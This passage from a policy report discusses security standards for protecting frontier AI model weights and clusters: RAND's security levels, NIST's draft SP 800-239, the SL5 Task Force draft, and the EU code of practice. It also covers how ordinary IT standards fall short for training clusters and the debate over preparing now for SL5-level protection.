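**The SL5 draft.** Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded a year earlier. The draft is also an overlay on SP 800-53. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare and leaves out many others that SL5 would need. Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions but say these contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

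Voluntary standards can become binding through contracts. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's analysis from August 2026, notes that US government contractors already have to apply SP 800-53 under federal purchasing rules. The final SP 800-239 could enter contracts in the same way. The firm advises companies to ask NIST for enough flexibility while they can still influence the text. It also notes that the draft describes security as a responsibility shared by data centre operators, model owners and users, but emphasises the operators' duties more.

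The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, offers these providers one way to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's requirement applies either way.

| Document | Status | Binding? |
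|---|---|---|
| RAND's Security Levels | Published in 2024 | No |
| NIST's SP 800-239 | Draft of July 2026 | Not on private companies, unless a contract requires it |
| NIST's control overlays | In preparation | No |
| SL5 draft | Version 0.1, March 2026 | No |
| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025 | Voluntary, but supports a binding duty |

### Where ordinary security standards fall short

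Companies can already follow well-established standards for ordinary data centres and office IT. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation examined the most widely used ones, including NIST's general frameworks, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, a common type of security audit. It concluded that they were not designed for training advanced AI models, though it considers many of their measures essential for AI too. The problem is what the standards assume about the system a company is protecting.

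The last column of the table applies the think tank's findings on training clusters to the example company's serving system, which is an inference.

| What ordinary standards tend to assume | What differs in an AI training cluster | Consequence for the example company |
|---|---|---|
| Security staff can inspect traffic where it enters the network | Most traffic stays inside the cluster, in volumes too large to inspect | Inspect traffic at the gateway and restrict which nodes can exchange data |
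| The critical data is in familiar files and databases | Weights, training runs and checkpoints are also critical | List every stored copy of the model and who can change it |
| Management systems are supporting equipment | An intruder in them can spread across the whole cluster | Protect the management network at least as well as the nodes |
| Buyers can put pressure on suppliers | A few suppliers make most of the specialised hardware | Don't count on a buyer of 40 servers being able to change a chip maker's firmware |
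| Staff can isolate a suspicious machine | Every hour of lost computing is expensive | Decide in advance who may take nodes out of service |

A checkpoint is a saved, portable copy of a model partway through training. Someone who alters one can corrupt everything trained from it afterwards. Engineers may think of checkpoints as ordinary backups because they need them to resume after a failure, but the think tank recommends treating the places where companies store them as highly privileged systems.

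The rule in the last row can be more disruptive in an AI service than in an office network. Isolating an infected laptop inconveniences one employee, but isolating one of the example company's nodes removes 5 per cent of the service's capacity, and isolating the scheduler could prevent all 40 nodes from receiving new work. The think tank therefore recommends separate response plans for AI incidents such as stolen weights and altered checkpoints. It also wants the industry to agree on names for these incidents, since companies cannot easily compare or report events they describe differently.

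The think tank says that until a dedicated standard exists, AI companies have to treat their clusters as ordinary data centres or invent their own controls. It recommends starting from the "high-impact" set of measures in NIST's catalogue and recording where AI hardware needs something different. NIST (2026) assumes in its outline for predictive AI that an organisation has already put the less demanding "moderate" set in place. The high-impact set is a more sensible starting point for a company whose model would attract state-backed thieves.

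### What developers disclose

Developers have described parts of their security, but these descriptions are hard to match to RAND's levels. For example, Anthropic's ASL-3 protections have a similar aim to RAND's SL3, but this does not mean Anthropic has every measure RAND lists for SL3. OpenAI announced stricter network controls after the July 2026 incident, but the announcement did not include test results.

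Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated in her talk *Security* on 30 May 2025 that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3. She said a few might have had some SL4 measures, while others were far behind. She also said that this was her own estimate and that no company had stated its level publicly. Her work with these companies gives the estimate some weight, but she did not explain how she reached it or name the companies at each level. The estimate is also about a year and a half old and predates both 2026 incidents at OpenAI.

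Commitments are easier to check than actual security, because companies publish them. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, criticised two companies' commitments in 2025. He found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. He wrote that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. His criticism concerns the policies of the time, and a company's actual security may be stronger than its commitments.

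Companies have good reasons to keep some details of their defences secret, since a full description would help attackers. RAND accepts this but argues that an AI company's security also affects the public, so outsiders need some way to judge it. RAND also says that determining which real systems meet a given security level is difficult and even controversial.

An outside test could provide evidence of isolation without revealing the network's layout. At SL3, RAND asks for an elite external team with a large budget and access to the system's design and code, and the team also has to test what an insider could do. At SL4, testers have to try to steal the weights, both by hand and with automated tools. For the example company, a useful public summary would state when the test took place, whether the team started from an office laptop, whether it reached a control process and how long the defenders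 took to notice.

Much of the outside work described so far does not show how well AI companies isolate their serving and control systems. The AISI and CISA exercises did not test these companies' own networks. The forensic investigation at OpenAI in May 2026 provides some evidence about that incident, but not about how well the barriers around the company's serving system would hold up against an attacker who tried to cross them.

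### Whether to prepare for SL5 now

The main argument for starting now is that some measures, such as secure buildings and accelerators that protect their own memory, take years to build. Thiergart and colleagues argue that a company can't add them quickly once it discovers it needs them.

They want AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their main concern is a company that is close to automating its own AI research, when stealing or sabotaging its models would be most valuable to a rival state. They note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The draft allows six months to activate SL5, so a company that gained the option at the end of 2028 and used all six months would reach SL5 in mid-2029. That could be too late, even if the preparations stayed on schedule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also says that,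 without a change of course, automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5. This is an advocate's forecast, since the institute hosts the task force.

Nevo makes a similar case for the United States as a whole. He proposes that the government pay to develop tools, build small pilot facilities for running models, and then build full-scale secure data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. In an emergency, the pilot facilities could also house a model whose dangerous abilities were discovered only after training. He argues that creating this option does not in itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to use the tools until they are needed.

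The objections are largely about how SL5 would affect daily work. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Thiergart herself said in 2025 that the strict compartments typical of US government programmes, where each person sees only a small part of the work, would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She also considered government security clearances too slow for the industry, and pointed out that many of its technical staff are not US citizens and that few engineers would move to a remote data centre. In response, the SL5 draft proposes its own five-tier system of staff vetting, but expresses uncertainty about whether private vetting can be good enough without government help.

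Competition makes these costs harder to accept. A company that restricts its researchers may fall behind rivals that do not, and it bears the full cost of protection that also benefits others. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor for use in a future war. The backdoor would not reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to pay to find it. He concludes that the government has to intervene. Thiergart suggested rewarding companies that reach SL4 or SL5, for example with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations.

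Nevo's distinction between preparing for SL5 and activating it resolves part of the objection. Asking a chip maker for better memory protection costs little and does not slow anyone's research. But a company has to pay for secure buildings even if it never activates SL5, and the engineers who design them cannot spend that time defending against more common attacks. The distinction also leaves open who would decide to activate SL5. A company leading a close race would have the most to protect, but also the strongest reason to put off anything that slowed it down.

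The example company can divide its network, give administrators dedicated machines and sign its updates without settling this dispute, because none of these measures requires new chips or special buildings. They would also help against attackers much weaker than those SL5 is meant to stop. The company could reasonably postpone the most expensive SL5 measures until it has a model that a state would make a top-priority target, but it should ask about memory protection the next time it orders accelerators.
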